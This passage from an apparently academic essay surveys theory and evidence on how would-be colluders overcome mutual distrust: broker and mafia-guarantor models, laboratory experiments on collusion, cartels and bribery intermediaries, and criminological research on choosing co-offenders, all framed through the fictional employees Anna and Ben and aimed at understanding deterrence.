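The owner must also be able to approach the inspector directly. If he can reach the inspector only through the broker, his alternative is the full $10,000 penalty, so he will accept a fixed bribe of $9,000, which leaves him $1,000 better off, and collusion always succeeds. The employer may not mind, because the owner now expects to lose $9,000 by breaking the rule, compared with $7,000 when he made his own offers, and so breaks it less often.

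Ortner and Chassang analyze the general case, in which the owner and the monitor can use any bargaining procedure that leaves both at least as well off as they would be without a deal. Random pay still saves the employer money if the procedure gives the owner's interests more weight than the monitor's, and the best such procedure is a single price that monitors take or leave. If the monitor's interests have at least as much weight as the owner's, the monitor captures everything that the bribe saves, and the employer doesn't need to pay anything extra to deter the crime.

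A broker who learns the inspector's pay can solve the problem of hidden information, which enforcement alone does not. He has the owner offer just over $4,000 to one inspector and just over $9,000 to the other, and both accept. The owner gains $3,500 on average, $500 more than he could make alone, so the broker can charge him at most $500. For the employer, the result is much the same as openly paying everyone $6,500. The broker may not need a leak from the payroll office to learn the pay. If he handles several bribes for the same inspector, he can see which ones the inspector turns down, so the employer would have to change the pay often to keep it secret.

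### Protection as a product

Gambetta's theory of the mafia concerns people who would pay for an outside guarantor. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit 2001), an economist's study of private enforcement, repeats a story from Gambetta's 1993 book on the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder explained that when the butcher came to buy an animal, each man knew the other wanted to cheat him, the breeder by handing over a poor animal and the butcher by not paying. So they needed a third man, Peppe, and both paid him a percentage. He took 2% when he mainly supplied information, and more when he also guaranteed the animal and the payment.

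Gambetta argued that a mafioso sells protection, including protection against being cheated, and that violence is one of his tools. He thought a man who sold only information would not develop the traits of a mafioso, and that competition among guarantors was perhaps the most common reason for violence.

Customers are partly buying what Gambetta calls "protection against oneself". A breeder who lets Peppe punish him for cheating gives the butcher a reason to believe him. Schelling's right to be sued makes a person credible in the same way, with a court in Peppe's role. Dixit adds that this protection is worth paying for only if the other side has signed up too, since a promise to be honest is of little use when dealing with someone who is free to cheat.

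Peppe has customers because people distrust each other, and Gambetta argued that he gains by maintaining that distrust. Dixit agrees only in part. In his model, a broker gains by ignoring the cheating of people who haven't paid him, because their losses make his service more valuable. But the broker also benefits when some cheats become publicly known without his help, because his customers then gain less by leaving him and cheating. If too many become known, nobody needs him. This could somewhat reassure an employer, since a broker who sells trust to a few pairs of employees has no interest in spreading it to the rest.

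### When a profit-seeking enforcer stays honest

Peppe could cheat as well. Dixit's *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004) treats enforcement for profit as one of several ways in which people do business where the state does not enforce contracts. In his model, members of two large groups, such as buyers and sellers, meet in pairs and hardly ever meet the same person twice, so they have little reason to be honest with each other. But the broker deals with every customer repeatedly, so he turns a single meeting between strangers into two lasting relationships with himself.

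The guarantor can extort a customer, for example by threatening to tell others falsely that the customer is a cheat. He can also double-cross a customer by taking money from the other side to let it cheat that customer. No court stops him, so he stays honest only if his future fees are worth more than he could make by cheating now.

Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, reduces the problem to two limits on the fee. Let h be what each side gets from an honest deal, c what each gets if both cheat, and w what someone gets by cheating an honest partner. Let r be the interest rate that people apply to future gains from one deal to the next, including an allowance for the chance that one of them will be gone by then. (In terms of the discount factor used earlier, δ is 1/(1 + r).)

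A customer who cheats gains w − h once but loses h − c − f on every later deal, because the broker no longer serves him. The customer stays honest if f is at most (h − c) − r(w − h). The broker can charge a cheat up to w − h for ignoring the cheating, but he then loses the victim's fees, which are worth f/r. The broker stays honest if f is at least r(w − h).

Suppose each side earns $1,000 from an honest deal and $400 if both cheat, while a side that cheats an honest partner earns $1,600. If r is 10%, the fee must be between $60 and $540. If r is 50%, only a fee of $300 works, and at higher rates no fee does. The lower limit means that customers should be wary of a broker who charges little, because he has little to lose by betraying them.

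A broker who inflicts punishment can charge more than one who only passes on information. He does not have to leave his customers a share of the gain to keep them honest, and nobody can cheat them without being punished, so people who don't join him may be unable to trade at all. In the example he could charge up to $1,000, although honesty adds only $600 to what each side would otherwise get. But punishing people is expensive and dangerous, and he can avoid having to do it by betraying his customer, which gives him a reason to double-cross that a broker who only passes on information lacks.

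Customers may not be able to tell when the broker has been dishonest, because some partners cheat whatever he does, and a customer who loses money may simply have been unlucky. In the fuller model of 2001, customers who have been cheated leave the broker with a certain probability. If they seldom leave, only a high fee keeps him honest. If they leave readily, they expect the relationship to be short, so they will pay less for it. Sometimes no fee is both high enough to keep him honest and low enough for customers to accept. Anna could not tell whether the broker had been dishonest either, because if auditors appeared at her desk, she would not know whether Ben, the broker or a routine check had brought them.

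These arrangements work better when the broker expects a long career. If protection is very profitable, rivals will fight to take it over, and a broker who may not last has more reason to cheat while he can. Dixit concludes that it may be impossible to sustain a trustworthy broker in the trades where he would be most useful, and suggests that something similar may have happened in Russia in the 1990s. The same reasoning suggests that frequent arrests, besides removing individual brokers, make the remaining ones less trustworthy.

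Anna is in a worse position than Dixit's customers, who return for every deal and can punish a dishonest broker by taking their fees elsewhere. She plans to steal only once, so her broker has a reason to treat her well only if other clients would hear that he had cheated her, and she can hardly complain in public. His fees are also small compared with what he could take. If he holds $640,000 in deposits and earns $40,000 a job, and absconding would lose him one such job every year from then on, honesty pays only if his discount rate, r, is no more than 6.25% a year. That rate has to cover his yearly chance of arrest as well as his impatience.

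Extortion is an even greater danger. In Dixit's model, a customer responds to a demand for a second fee by ending the relationship. The broker therefore has no reason to make the demand if his costs are small and he values a fee due next time at more than half of one paid today. Anna can't end the relationship so easily, because her broker can threaten her with a loss of $900,000, 45 times what he earned from her.

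### Separate dealing

Dixit's broker deals with each customer separately, and a broker between colluders could do the same. Anna and Ben would each make their promises to the broker, and would have to judge his character more than each other's.

A broker who approaches people one at a time and names nobody until both have agreed removes part of the danger in asking, because an honest colleague can report only the broker. Anna needed a factor of 81 in the office of ten colleagues partly because most of them were honest and would report her. With a broker, she could still be betrayed by a partner who agrees and informs later. If the two kinds of corruptible colleague are equally common, as they were in that office, she needs a factor of about eleven after accounting for the fee.

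Separate dealing helps colluders even more when they never learn each other's names. A treacherous partner can then report only the broker, so Anna's safety depends on whether the broker talks. Her partner's character hardly matters, but the broker has to be at least 91.8% reliable.

A broker helps more as the group grows. Suppose ten people have to act together and each is 98% reliable. If they all know one another, each depends on nine others, and the chance that all nine stay quiet is about 83%, which is too low for anyone with Anna's stakes to take part. If each knows only a broker, who is also 98% reliable, each has a 98% chance of not being betrayed.

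But the broker is now a single point of failure. An ordinary member who informs can give the police only one name, while the broker can give them ten. If a member informs and leads the police to the broker, the safety of the other nine depends on what the broker does under arrest.

The broker's temptation to inform also grows with his business. A broker who has served fifty pairs can name a hundred people, and prosecutors would presumably offer him more for those names than they would offer Ben for Anna's. More clients mean more future fees too, and in Dixit's model those fees keep him honest. An arrest ends the fees, but he can still trade the names for a lighter sentence.

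Anonymity doesn't help Anna and Ben, because an investigator who finds the false invoice will see both their signatures on it. With a broker involved, three people might confess instead of two.

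## Laboratory experiments on distrust and on go-betweens

An experimenter can count the people who don't dare to collude by giving every pair the same chance to cheat and noting who turns it down. But most participants in these experiments were students playing for modest sums, and none could lose a job or go to prison. Their choices are still a useful check on the model of Anna and Ben, because an experimenter can set the ratio of loss to gain even with a few euros.

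### A dice game with room for betrayal

Andrighetto and colleagues had 378 students in Rome play a game for 30 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round a player could stay out and receive 2 tokens, or enter and look for a partner. The players ranked the other members of their group, and the computer used the rankings to pair those who had entered.

The computer then chose one of the pair to go first. That player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that many tokens. If the second report was one lower than the first, the second player earned the sum of the two and the first player earned nothing. Otherwise, neither player earned anything.

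Nobody could check the dice, so two players who trusted each other could both report a six and earn 6 tokens each. But a second player who reported a five after the first reported a six would earn 11.

According to standard theory, everyone should stay out. A selfish second player will undercut any number above one. A first player who expects this will report a one, and each will earn 1 token, less than the 2 they would have had by staying out. Honest players should stay out too, because their rolls would seldom match and they would earn only 1.07 tokens on average. Entering makes sense for someone who expects a partner to lie but not to betray them, or who hopes to betray a trusting partner.

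The experiment had three versions, which differed in what players knew about each other. In one, players saw only the number their current partner had reported in the previous round. In another, they also saw a symbol, such as a star, that identified the partner throughout, so they could gradually work out who was reliable. In the third, public version, they saw the latest number and symbol of every group member who had played in the previous round.

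| | Partner's last report | Partner's last report and symbol | Everyone's last report and symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players who chose to enter | 84.0% | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| First players who reported a six | 21.6% | 26.1% | 52.5% |
| Second players who matched a six | 41.7% | 44.7% | 73.9% |
| Pairs in which both reported a six | 9.0% | 11.7% | 38.8% |
| Pairs in which the second player betrayed the first | 37.4% | 38.8% | 31.2% |

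Betrayal was common even when histories were public, yet participants chose to enter more than 80% of the time in every version. Entry declined only slowly in the two versions with less information. This counts against the idea that distrust keeps people from colluding when little is at stake.

The stakes explain much of it. Compared with staying out, a first player who reports a six gains 4 tokens if the partner matches it and loses 2 otherwise. By the formula used for Anna, L/(g + L), the risk is worth taking if the partner is more than one-third likely to match. Second players matched more often than that in all three versions. Anna has nine times as much to lose as to gain, so she would need a partner more than 90% likely to keep faith, well above the 74% seen in the public version.

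If anything, the first players were too cautious. In the two versions with less information, a reported six earned them between 2.5 and 2.7 tokens on average, but they reported one only about a quarter of the time. (Some of them may have saved their sixes for partners who looked reliable, in which case a bolder policy would have earned less.)

Betrayal in this game also mostly moves tokens from one player to the other, since the traitor takes 11 of the 12 that the two could have shared. The computer assigned the roles at random, so anyone who entered was as likely to get the chance to betray as to be exposed to betrayal. No player could inform on another or end a round below zero, so the game tests only one of Anna's fears, that a partner will take all the money.

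When a first player reported a one, between 22% and 39% of second players reported a higher number, and both players lost their token as a result. Andrighetto and colleagues think these second players were probably either punishing their partners for aiming so low or showing future partners that they were willing to lie.

### What a public record does

The public version shows that would-be cheats collude much better when they know more about each other. The record showed who was willing to report high numbers, and that was enough to more than triple the share of pairs who reached the best joint lie, even though it left out who had played with whom. Without that information, a reported five might have been a betrayal or just a moderate lie by a first player.

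Part of the difference may come from chance differences in who took part. In the public version, 36% of the students had taken part in more than five earlier experiments, compared with 5% and 11% in the other two versions. The students in the public version also reported higher numbers in a preliminary task where they rolled dice alone, averaging 4.49 compared with about 3.9. Joint sixes were already more common among them in the first round, when there was no history to see. However, Andrighetto and colleagues got the same results when they repeated their analysis without the eight public groups that had lied most in the preliminary task, which makes this explanation less likely.

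The preliminary task also let them check which students betrayed their partners. For every extra point in a student's average report when alone, the chance that the student would betray a partner rose by 5.6 percentage points. Age, sex, attitude to risk and willingness to lie to another student for money in a separate task made no difference. The last result is odd, because lying to another student seems closer to betrayal than cheating an experimenter does.

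This supports only half of the villain's paradox. Students who cheated alone were worse partners, but they were no more likely to enter. Nearly everyone entered, which left little room for a difference. Andrighetto and colleagues estimate that about 54% of reports in the solo task were honest, yet only 13.5% of later decisions were to stay out. Many honest students apparently didn't see entering as wrong, and some may have hoped that a partner would do the lying. Anna could not expect so many people to be willing to join a theft from her employer.

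It is harder to say whether people lie more in pairs than alone. Andrighetto and colleagues compare the two by counting sixes, and find that second players usually reported fewer than they had alone. But a second player who reports a five to gain at a partner's expense is hardly more honest than one who reports a six.

The players also stayed in the same groups of six, so they had reason to think about later rounds. Klaus Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), which Andrighetto and colleagues cite, tested what happens when an employer removes that reason. It found less bribery in pairs reshuffled every round than in pairs who stayed together, as the discount factor predicts. But rotation may achieve less in an organisation where people know who is corrupt, because players in the dice game often changed partners and still colluded well when everyone's record was public.

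### When a partner can inform

The dice game leaves out the danger that would harm Anna most. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2011; journal version 2015), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues studied that danger with 256 students at another university in Rome.

The computer put the students in pairs, and each student played a firm selling goods similar to the other's. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, worth €0.50, compared with 180 points each if both charged 9. If one firm charged 7 while its rival charged 9, it earned 296 points and its rival earned 20. After each round, the pair had an 85% chance of playing another.

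Before setting prices, each student could ask to discuss them. If both asked, they had 30 seconds to agree on a price, but neither had to keep to it. Talking counted as forming an illegal cartel. Either member could then report it secretly, before the prices appeared on the screen, or openly afterwards. If neither reported it, the computer, acting as the competition authority, had a fixed probability of discovering the cartel and fining both.

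Without leniency, both members paid the full fine if either reported. With leniency, a student who reported alone paid nothing and the partner paid in full. If both reported, each paid half. The table shows how often students who were not already in a cartel asked to talk.

| Fine in points | Chance of outside detection | Asked to talk, no leniency | Asked to talk, leniency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
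| None | None | Just under 78% | Not tested |
| 1,000 | None | 53.8% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 37.8% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 10% | 59.0% | 34.4% |
| 200, with reporting impossible | 10% | 31.8% | Not tested |

The most striking result is in the second row, where a fine of 1,000 points with leniency cut attempts from 78% to 28% even though the authority never found a cartel by itself. The standard economic theory of crime predicts that a fine would deter nobody in this case, because people weigh a fine by the chance that the authorities will catch them, and that chance was zero.

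The students had good reason to be afraid. Under leniency, someone who undercuts the agreed price does best to report the cartel at the same time and so avoid any fine. The loyal partner loses the sale and is also fined 1,000 points. In the version with no outside detection, students broke a price agreement 20 times and secretly reported the cartel every time.

### How much trust a fine demands

Bigoni and colleagues express this fear as a demand for trust, which is how likely a partner must be to keep to the price before it is worth a student doing the same. This minimum chance is A/(A + B), where A is what the student loses by staying loyal to a cheat instead of cheating too, and B is what the student gains by staying loyal to a loyal partner instead of cheating. The formula has the same form as Anna's threshold.

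To apply this formula to the experiment's payoffs, suppose that the two agree on a price of 9, that a cheat charges 7, and that both return to the competitive price for good once anyone has cheated. With an 85% chance of another round, staying loyal to a loyal partner is worth 180/0.15, or 1,200 points. Cheating that partner brings 296 at once and about 567 in later rounds, or 863 in all, so B is 337.

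Without leniency, a student who stays loyal while the partner cheats earns 20, but would have earned 171 by cheating too. A is the difference, 151, and the partner has to be at least about 31% likely to stay loyal. With leniency and a fine of 1,000, the loyal student also pays the full fine, but would have paid only 500 if both had cheated and reported. This raises A by 500 to 651 and the minimum chance to 66%, so the pair needs more than twice as much trust even though nobody outside it is investigating.

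On the same assumptions, the threshold under leniency is about 50% with a fine of 200 and a 10% chance of detection, and 75% with a fine of 1,000 and a 2% chance. Attempts fell as the threshold rose, from 34.4% at the lowest threshold to 28.0% and then 25.1% at the highest. The drop from 28.0% to 25.1% is small enough to be due to chance.

Distrust probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 78%. Without leniency, a fine with no outside detection leaves the threshold at 31%, so the fine should have made no difference, but attempts still dropped to 53.8%. Bigoni and colleagues point out that the instructions for students who faced no fine did not call cartels illegal. The others may have held back partly because they were told they were breaking a rule. They may also have worried about spite, since a cheated partner could report at his own expense, and did so in about one case in eight. The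 gap of 26 percentage points between the versions with and without leniency is a cleaner measure of distrust, because students in both versions faced the same fine and knew that cartels were illegal.

A cartel needed two willing people, so modest reluctance in each prevented most cartels. With leniency, a fine of 1,000 and no outside detection, students asked to talk 28% of the time, but both members of a pair asked only 9.1% of the time. The rate for both asking fell to 4% when the authority had a 2% chance of finding the cartel.

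The cartels that did form kept prices higher. Pairs who had talked charged an average of 7.9 under leniency with no outside detection, compared with 4.9 when there was no fine. One explanation is that only students who trusted their partners still asked to talk, and that these students tended to keep their promises. If so, leniency would leave a company with fewer corrupt pairs, but the remaining ones would be harder to break up.

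### Informing as a threat that holds partners together

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. With a small fine and no leniency, students asked to talk 59.0% of the time when they could report a cartel and only 31.8% of the time when they could not. Being able to report seems to have made collusion more attractive, because a student who was cheated could punish the cheat by reporting the cartel. Cheated students did this in about 20% of cases when the fine was 200. When the fine was 1,000 and the authority had a 2% chance of finding the cartel, only one in 37 did, because reporting would have cost them far more than the cheating had.

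The authority was in effect enforcing the cartel's agreement without knowing it. Leniency removes most of this benefit, because the cheat can report before the victim does. The evidence is thin, however, because Bigoni and colleagues ran the version without reporting only once, with 32 students who all played against one another. A few unusually cautious people could therefore have affected the result. The same is true of the version with no fine.

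Gambetta and Przepiorka tested a more deliberate use of the same threat. In their experiment, 186 students in Bologna played a game modelled on a robbery. Two players each decide whether to stay out or go ahead, and if either stays out, each keeps €4.50. If both go ahead, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, so that each gets €6.50, or keep €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1. Two players who would both keep the loot can expect only €3.75 each, so they should stay out.

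After eight rounds, the experimenters gave each player a permanent label. The 94 who had chosen at least three times to go ahead and keep the loot became "hawks", and the other 92 became "doves". The doves included people who had mostly stayed out, so they were not necessarily generous. In the next nine rounds, each player's partner could see the label. In the nine after that, players chose whether to show it.

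For some of the students, a hawk whose label was visible could be penalised. If both players went ahead, the exposed hawk's partner could pay €0.50 after the round to have €4 taken from the hawk. The penalty stood in for reporting a past offence to the authorities. A hawk who kept the loot and was penalised ended up with €4.50, less than the €6.50 from sharing. Two exposed hawks could each threaten the other. The table shows what hawks chose when they met another hawk and both labels were visible, calculated from the statistical estimates that Gambetta and Przepiorka published with the paper.

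| How the labels became visible | Penalty possible | Go ahead and share | Go ahead and keep the loot | Stay out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatically | No | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Both hawks chose to show them | No | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Both hawks chose to show them | Yes | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Pairs of hawks who voluntarily gave each other the means of punishment cooperated about as much as pairs of doves, but very few hawks did this. Hawks showed their labels 44% of the time when this was harmless and only 22% when it exposed them to the penalty. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted that hawks would show their labels more often when exposed to the penalty. Doves, who risked nothing, showed their labels 84% of the time in both cases.

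The hawks gained little by hiding, because their partners generally assumed that anyone without a label was a hawk. Gambetta and Przepiorka think that most of them followed the ordinary instinct to conceal bad behaviour and did not see how exposure could help them. Anna might well see how exposure could help her and still not want to go first.

### Hostage or signal?

The few hawks who chose to be exposed to the penalty may have cooperated because they feared it, or because they were already the most reliable hawks. A hawk who plans to keep the loot has more to fear from the penalty than one who plans to share, so choosing to be exposed also signals good intentions. The experiment cannot separate the two effects when players choose for themselves.

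The automatic labels come closer to isolating the threat, since every hawk was exposed to it whatever he intended. The penalty had a weaker effect with these labels. Sharing between hawks rose from 23% to 39%, but sharing between doves rose by about as much, from 63% to 79%, though nobody could penalise a dove. The students who played with the penalty may simply have been a more cooperative group. The fall in betrayal is better evidence that the threat had an effect, because the share of hawks who chose to keep the loot from another hawk fell by 25 points, compared with 8 points among doves.

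A guarantor might ask both partners for damaging information before arranging a fraud. If he demanded it from everyone, he would get something like the result with automatic labels, in which a third of hawks still chose betrayal. If he accepted only volunteers, his clients would probably be more reliable but far fewer.

The threat worked poorly when only one partner was exposed. When both labels were automatically visible and there was no penalty, hawks who met a dove chose to keep the loot 57% of the time and stayed out 7%. With the penalty, they chose to keep the loot 14% of the time and stayed out 55%. They were apparently afraid that a dove would punish them for their past whatever they did now. Anna would have the same worry about confessing an old offence to a colleague with a clean record.

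Even between two hawks, a threat works only if the victim is willing to carry it out. Punishing a partner costs €0.50 and cannot recover the money, so a selfish victim who will never meet that partner again has no reason to do it. Gambetta and Przepiorka calculate that if a proportion v of hawks would punish a betrayal, a hawk who keeps the loot expects 4.5v + 8.5(1 − v). This is less than the 6.5 from sharing only when v is more than one half.

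They argue that damaging secrets are most useful to wrongdoers when the authorities rarely find breaches themselves but reliably punish those that are reported. The practical lesson they draw for people who write rules is that an organisation with more rules than it can enforce gives its staff such secrets to use as hostages. If half of Anna's office has broken some minor rule that carries dismissal, she and Ben have something to exchange before their first theft.

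### A go-between who guarantees nothing

An intermediary may also increase corruption without making anyone more trustworthy. Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2013), in *Intermediaries in corruption*, tested whether a go-between makes bribery feel less wrong. Their experiment imitated petty bribery between private citizens and public officials.

The instructions for *Intermediaries in Corruption* describe groups of four: a citizen, an official, an intermediary and another member of society. Each participant began with 35 units of experimental money, at four units to the dollar, and never learned who the others were. The citizen could pay the intermediary a fee to pass to the official as a bribe. The experimenters also asked officials to state the smallest bribe they would accept. They did not tell the officials that the citizens would see this figure, so that the answers would reflect reluctance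 rather than bargaining.

Drugov and colleagues found that the intermediary reduced both citizens' and officials' moral reluctance to engage in bribery, and that corruption increased. *Intermediaries increase corruption* (2014), a press release from the Carlos III University of Madrid, describes the intermediary as merely passing on information and money. The researchers had not expected such a passive intermediary to have an effect.

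The model of Anna and Ben can include this effect as a moral cost, m, which Anna bears if she goes ahead. She now goes ahead only if qg − (1 − q)L exceeds m, so q must be above (L + m)/(g + L). If g is 1, L is 9 and m is 1 or more, no partner is reliable enough. Anna is then honest in the ordinary sense, because stealing would trouble her at least as much as the money is worth.

Suppose a go-between lowers her moral cost from 1.2 to 0.5. She can now be corrupted, but she still needs a partner who is at least 95% reliable. If he removed the moral cost entirely, the threshold would fall to 90%, as in the original example. A passive go-between can't lower it further, because he doesn't change what happens to her if Ben talks.

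The go-between's main effect is therefore to create more corruptible pairs. If go-betweens raised the share of corruptible employees from the earlier one in ten to two in ten, the number of random pairs in which both people were willing would rise from one in a hundred to four. The company would then rely on distrust to stop four times as many pairs, and on honesty to stop fewer. Delegating wrongdoing to an AI system might ease consciences in a similar way, but an experiment with human go-betweens cannot show whether it does.

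A go-between of this kind is also likely to matter most for small bribes. When neither side has much to lose, conscience may be the main obstacle, so removing it may be enough for the bribe to go ahead. Drugov is nevertheless cautious about banning intermediaries from public services, and says one would first have to weigh the benefits of honest ones.

### The missing guarantor

None of these five experiments includes a guarantor. The penalty in Bologna comes closest, because the computer always punished when a player asked it to. But the victim had to decide on the punishment and pay for it. The computer also had no interests of its own, so it lacked the features that make a human broker risky for Anna. It charged no fee, could not be bribed by the other side and would never confess to the police.

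The dice game would be easy to adapt. A third player could act as guarantor, holding a pair's winnings, paying them out only if the two reports matched, and taking a fee. The second player in the pair would then gain nothing by answering a six with a five, and each partner could pay almost 4 of the 6 tokens from a joint six and still do better than by staying out. If the players trusted this arrangement, far more than 9% to 12% of pairs should reach a joint six without a public record. In a second version, the guarantor could keep the tokens for himself. In a third, the partners could also inform on each other, as players could in the cartel experiment, and the guarantor could inform on them. Comparing the three versions would show how much of the guarantor's value to the colluders remains when they have to trust him too.

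## How offenders choose partners: interviews and arrest records

A computer paired the players in the laboratory, but offenders elsewhere have to find their own partners. According to routine activity theory, a standard account in criminology, a crime happens when a willing offender meets a suitable target that nobody is guarding. In *Searching for Suitable Co-Offenders*, Tremblay (1993) argued that crime also depends on whether the offender can find suitable partners, which most earlier researchers had taken for granted. Offenders choose partners by their own criteria and accept compromises, and he thought these choices affect which crimes they commit and how long their criminal careers last.

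Most offenders who find nobody suitable can still act alone, and they often do. Bright, Whelan and Morselli (2020), in *Understanding the structure and composition of co-offending networks in Australia*, analysed arrest data from 2011 to 2015. Co-offending, which means committing an offence with at least one other person, accounted for only 6% of offences in Melbourne and 4% in Sydney. In other studies of large sets of official records, the figure is usually between 10% and 20%.

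The share of offenders who have committed a crime with someone else is higher than the share of crimes committed jointly, at 17% in Melbourne and 13% in Sydney, partly because every joint crime involves at least two people. If a town has ten robberies by lone robbers and ten by pairs, all different people, half of the robberies are joint but two-thirds of the robbers had a partner.

A shoplifter may have no use for a partner, so these figures don't measure distrust. Bright, Whelan and Morselli cite research by Lantz and Ruback, who found that most burglars start out with partners and rely on them less with each further offence. Burglars may learn that partners are dangerous, or just learn to manage without them. Either way, many offenders seem to prefer working alone once they can, and Anna can't work alone under a two-person rule.

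### What offenders look for

*With a little help from my friends* draws on interviews with eight drug dealers who regularly worked with others. They wanted partners for their skills and contacts or for strength in numbers, and chose them mainly for trustworthiness and skill. They usually split the proceeds equally, and occasionally gave them to a partner who seemed to be in need. This is better behaviour than the villain's paradox would suggest. But the dealers were describing their own conduct, and the study included only people who still worked with partners, so it would have missed a dealer who gave up on partners after one robbed him.

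Outlaw motorcycle gangs have a formal procedure for finding partners. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2024) analysed interviews with 39 former members in Queensland. The gangs usually recruited people their members already knew, or people those contacts introduced, and both sides took a long time to get to know each other. Existing members sponsored newcomers, who served a trial period as a "prospect" or "nominee". A sponsor vouches for the newcomer much as a broker might vouch for Ben, and because the sponsor stays in the gang, a bad choice affects him too. However, the slow screening may have had little to do with crime. Members were drawn mainly by brotherhood and camaraderie, and a group looking for close friends might screen people just as slowly even if it never broke the law.

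*Recruitment Pathways into Organised Crime*, from the British security think tank RUSI, reports similar findings from other Australian interviews. Criminal groups were unlikely to recruit anyone they did not already know. One interviewee described members who had "played sports against each other and started using cannabis together".

An undercover officer can learn the right slang and invent a criminal record, but would struggle to fake a childhood on the same street as the offender. Gambetta treats time in prison as another sign that is hard to fake, because an officer would have to serve a sentence. Prison also lets inmates watch each other for months.

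Neither sign is nearly as good at exposing a disloyal criminal. Many informers have been to prison, and some presumably agreed to inform to avoid going back. In the office of ten colleagues, Anna needed one factor of nine to rule out the honest people and another factor of nine to rule out the traitor. A prison record might supply most of the first factor but little of the second.

Offenders can also test each other by starting with a low-risk job and gradually raising the stakes. *Organized Crime and Trust* (von Lampe and Johansen, 2004), a study of the black markets for alcohol in Norway and cigarettes in Germany, discusses this as one way criminals come to trust each other.

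Such a trial shows only how partners behave when betrayal would gain them little. Suppose Anna and Ben first cheat the company out of $500 in expenses. If half of all treacherous partners would betray her over that sum and no loyal one would, Ben's good behaviour doubles the odds that he is loyal, but Anna needs those odds to rise ninefold. Repeating the trial may not help, because the treacherous partners who pass the first one may all be waiting for the $200,000. The small theft does give each of them something damaging to hold over the other, which may be more useful to Anna than what she learns about Ben's character.

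### Neighbours and relatives

If offenders choose people they already trust, joint crime should be more common in places where people trust each other more easily. Schaefer, Rodriguez and Decker (2014), in *The Role of Neighborhood Context in Youth Co-Offending*, tested this using census data and the court records of 7,484 delinquent young people in a large metropolitan area. The young people were more likely to co-offend if they lived in neighbourhoods with more peers of their own race or ethnicity, less disadvantage, and fewer people moving in and out. Less disadvantaged, more settled neighbourhoods tend to have less crime, but young people there commit a larger share of their crimes together.

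Court records don't measure trust, so Schaefer and colleagues had to infer it from the make-up of each neighbourhood. But boys in settled neighbourhoods also know more boys their own age, so they might offend together more often even if they trusted each other no more than boys elsewhere do. The result should still interest employers, because long service and friendly relations may make staff less likely to steal while making it easier for those who would steal to do it together.

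*The determinants of group membership in organized crime in the UK* (Campana and Varese, 2022) reports a similar pattern in the area of one British police force. Two offenders were more likely to belong to the same organised crime group if they shared an ethnicity and nationality, had committed violence, and offended mostly in the same area. Campana and Varese suggest that recruiting locally and from a similar background discourages members from cheating each other. But the pattern would look much the same if offenders never thought about trust and worked with whoever lived nearby.

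Family ties within a gang are a further safeguard against disloyalty. In Oxford University's *Discussing violence creates trust among gang members*, Varese explains that a gang can easily track down a member who has relatives in the group, and that his disloyalty would put them in danger.

Campana and Varese's *Cooperation in criminal organizations* (2013), a wiretap study of a Camorra clan and a Russian mafia group, found that kinship was a weaker bond than shared knowledge of violence. Kinship still mattered in the Camorra clan, where members were in touch more often if both were close relatives of the boss. Because one talkative member can make every pair he belongs to look close, Campana and Varese could not treat the pairs as independent. They repeatedly shuffled the members' identities to see how strong a link chance alone would produce.

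That boss made his men share the guilt for each murder. According to a passage from the study that Washington Monthly quotes, he told them to shoot together, and everyone had to fire at least once. Nobody could then inform on the others without exposing himself.

Relatives can also be a danger. Von Lampe and Johansen found that family ties played a smaller part in the Norwegian alcohol trade than people tend to assume, and that abused wives and disgruntled relatives sometimes went to the authorities. In close-knit rural communities where many people distilled their own spirits, loyalty to the community seemed to matter more.

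### How long partnerships last

*Investigating the Stability of Co-Offending and Co-Offenders* (McGloin, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) followed a sample of young offenders in Philadelphia over time. They generally did not work with the same partner again, although frequent offenders were more likely to. *Offence versatility among co-offenders* (Bright, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies with similar results, including one by Charette and Papachristos (2017), and concludes that most partnerships end after a single joint offence. Charette and Papachristos also found that partnerships became stronger and lasted longer the more often the partners offended together.

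If most partnerships are this short, most partners can't be staying loyal for the sake of future crimes together, although their friendships and family ties may outlast the crime.

Police records also make partnerships look shorter than they are. Suppose every pair of burglars in a town commits five burglaries together, the police solve one in ten, and an arrest does not end the partnership. About 41% of the pairs would appear in the records, but only 8% would appear more than once, so four out of five recorded pairs would seem to have worked together only once.

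The strengthening of partnerships could be partly an illusion too. Imagine 100 pairs of offenders. Half are quarrelsome and have an 80% chance of splitting up after each crime, while the other half get on well and have a 20% chance. After the first crime, 50 pairs continue, 40 of which get on well. After the second, 34 of those 50 continue. The share that continues has risen from 50% to 68%, although the partners in each pair trust each other no more than they did at the start.

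### Partners who meet at work

Most of this research concerns gangs, street crime and teenagers, and much less of it covers people with jobs like Anna's. One team of criminologists interviewed six people convicted of bribery-related offences, and looked at other public cases, to learn how people with no history of corruption came to join corrupt schemes. The team borrowed an idea from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents and compared hidden weaknesses in an organisation to germs that lie dormant in a body until something triggers an illness. For bribery, this means looking at what was already wrong in an organisation before anyone offered a bribe. The team proposed a form of network analysis based on this idea to help prevent bribery.

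In the model, Anna and Ben are both corruptible from the start, and the difficulty is finding this out about each other. But if a would-be thief can corrupt an honest colleague, he doesn't have to find one who is already willing. He still takes a serious risk if he misjudges someone. In 2012 an English court jailed the cricketer Mervyn Westfield for four months for spot-fixing, which means secretly arranging a small part of a match so that gamblers can profit. The whistleblower was a teammate, Tony Palladino.

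All six interviewees had taken part in a scheme and been caught. Employees who turned down an invitation to join a similar scheme and never told anyone could say more about what deters people from joining, but they are much harder to find.

Von Lampe and Johansen thought that legal business was a more important source of trust between criminals than ethnicity, at least in the two markets they studied. Some of the smugglers had met as employer and employee, as colleagues, or as independent business partners, and both trades had close links to the transport industry. One Norwegian smuggler found it easier to get credit in the illegal trade because he had always paid his debts on time in his legal business.

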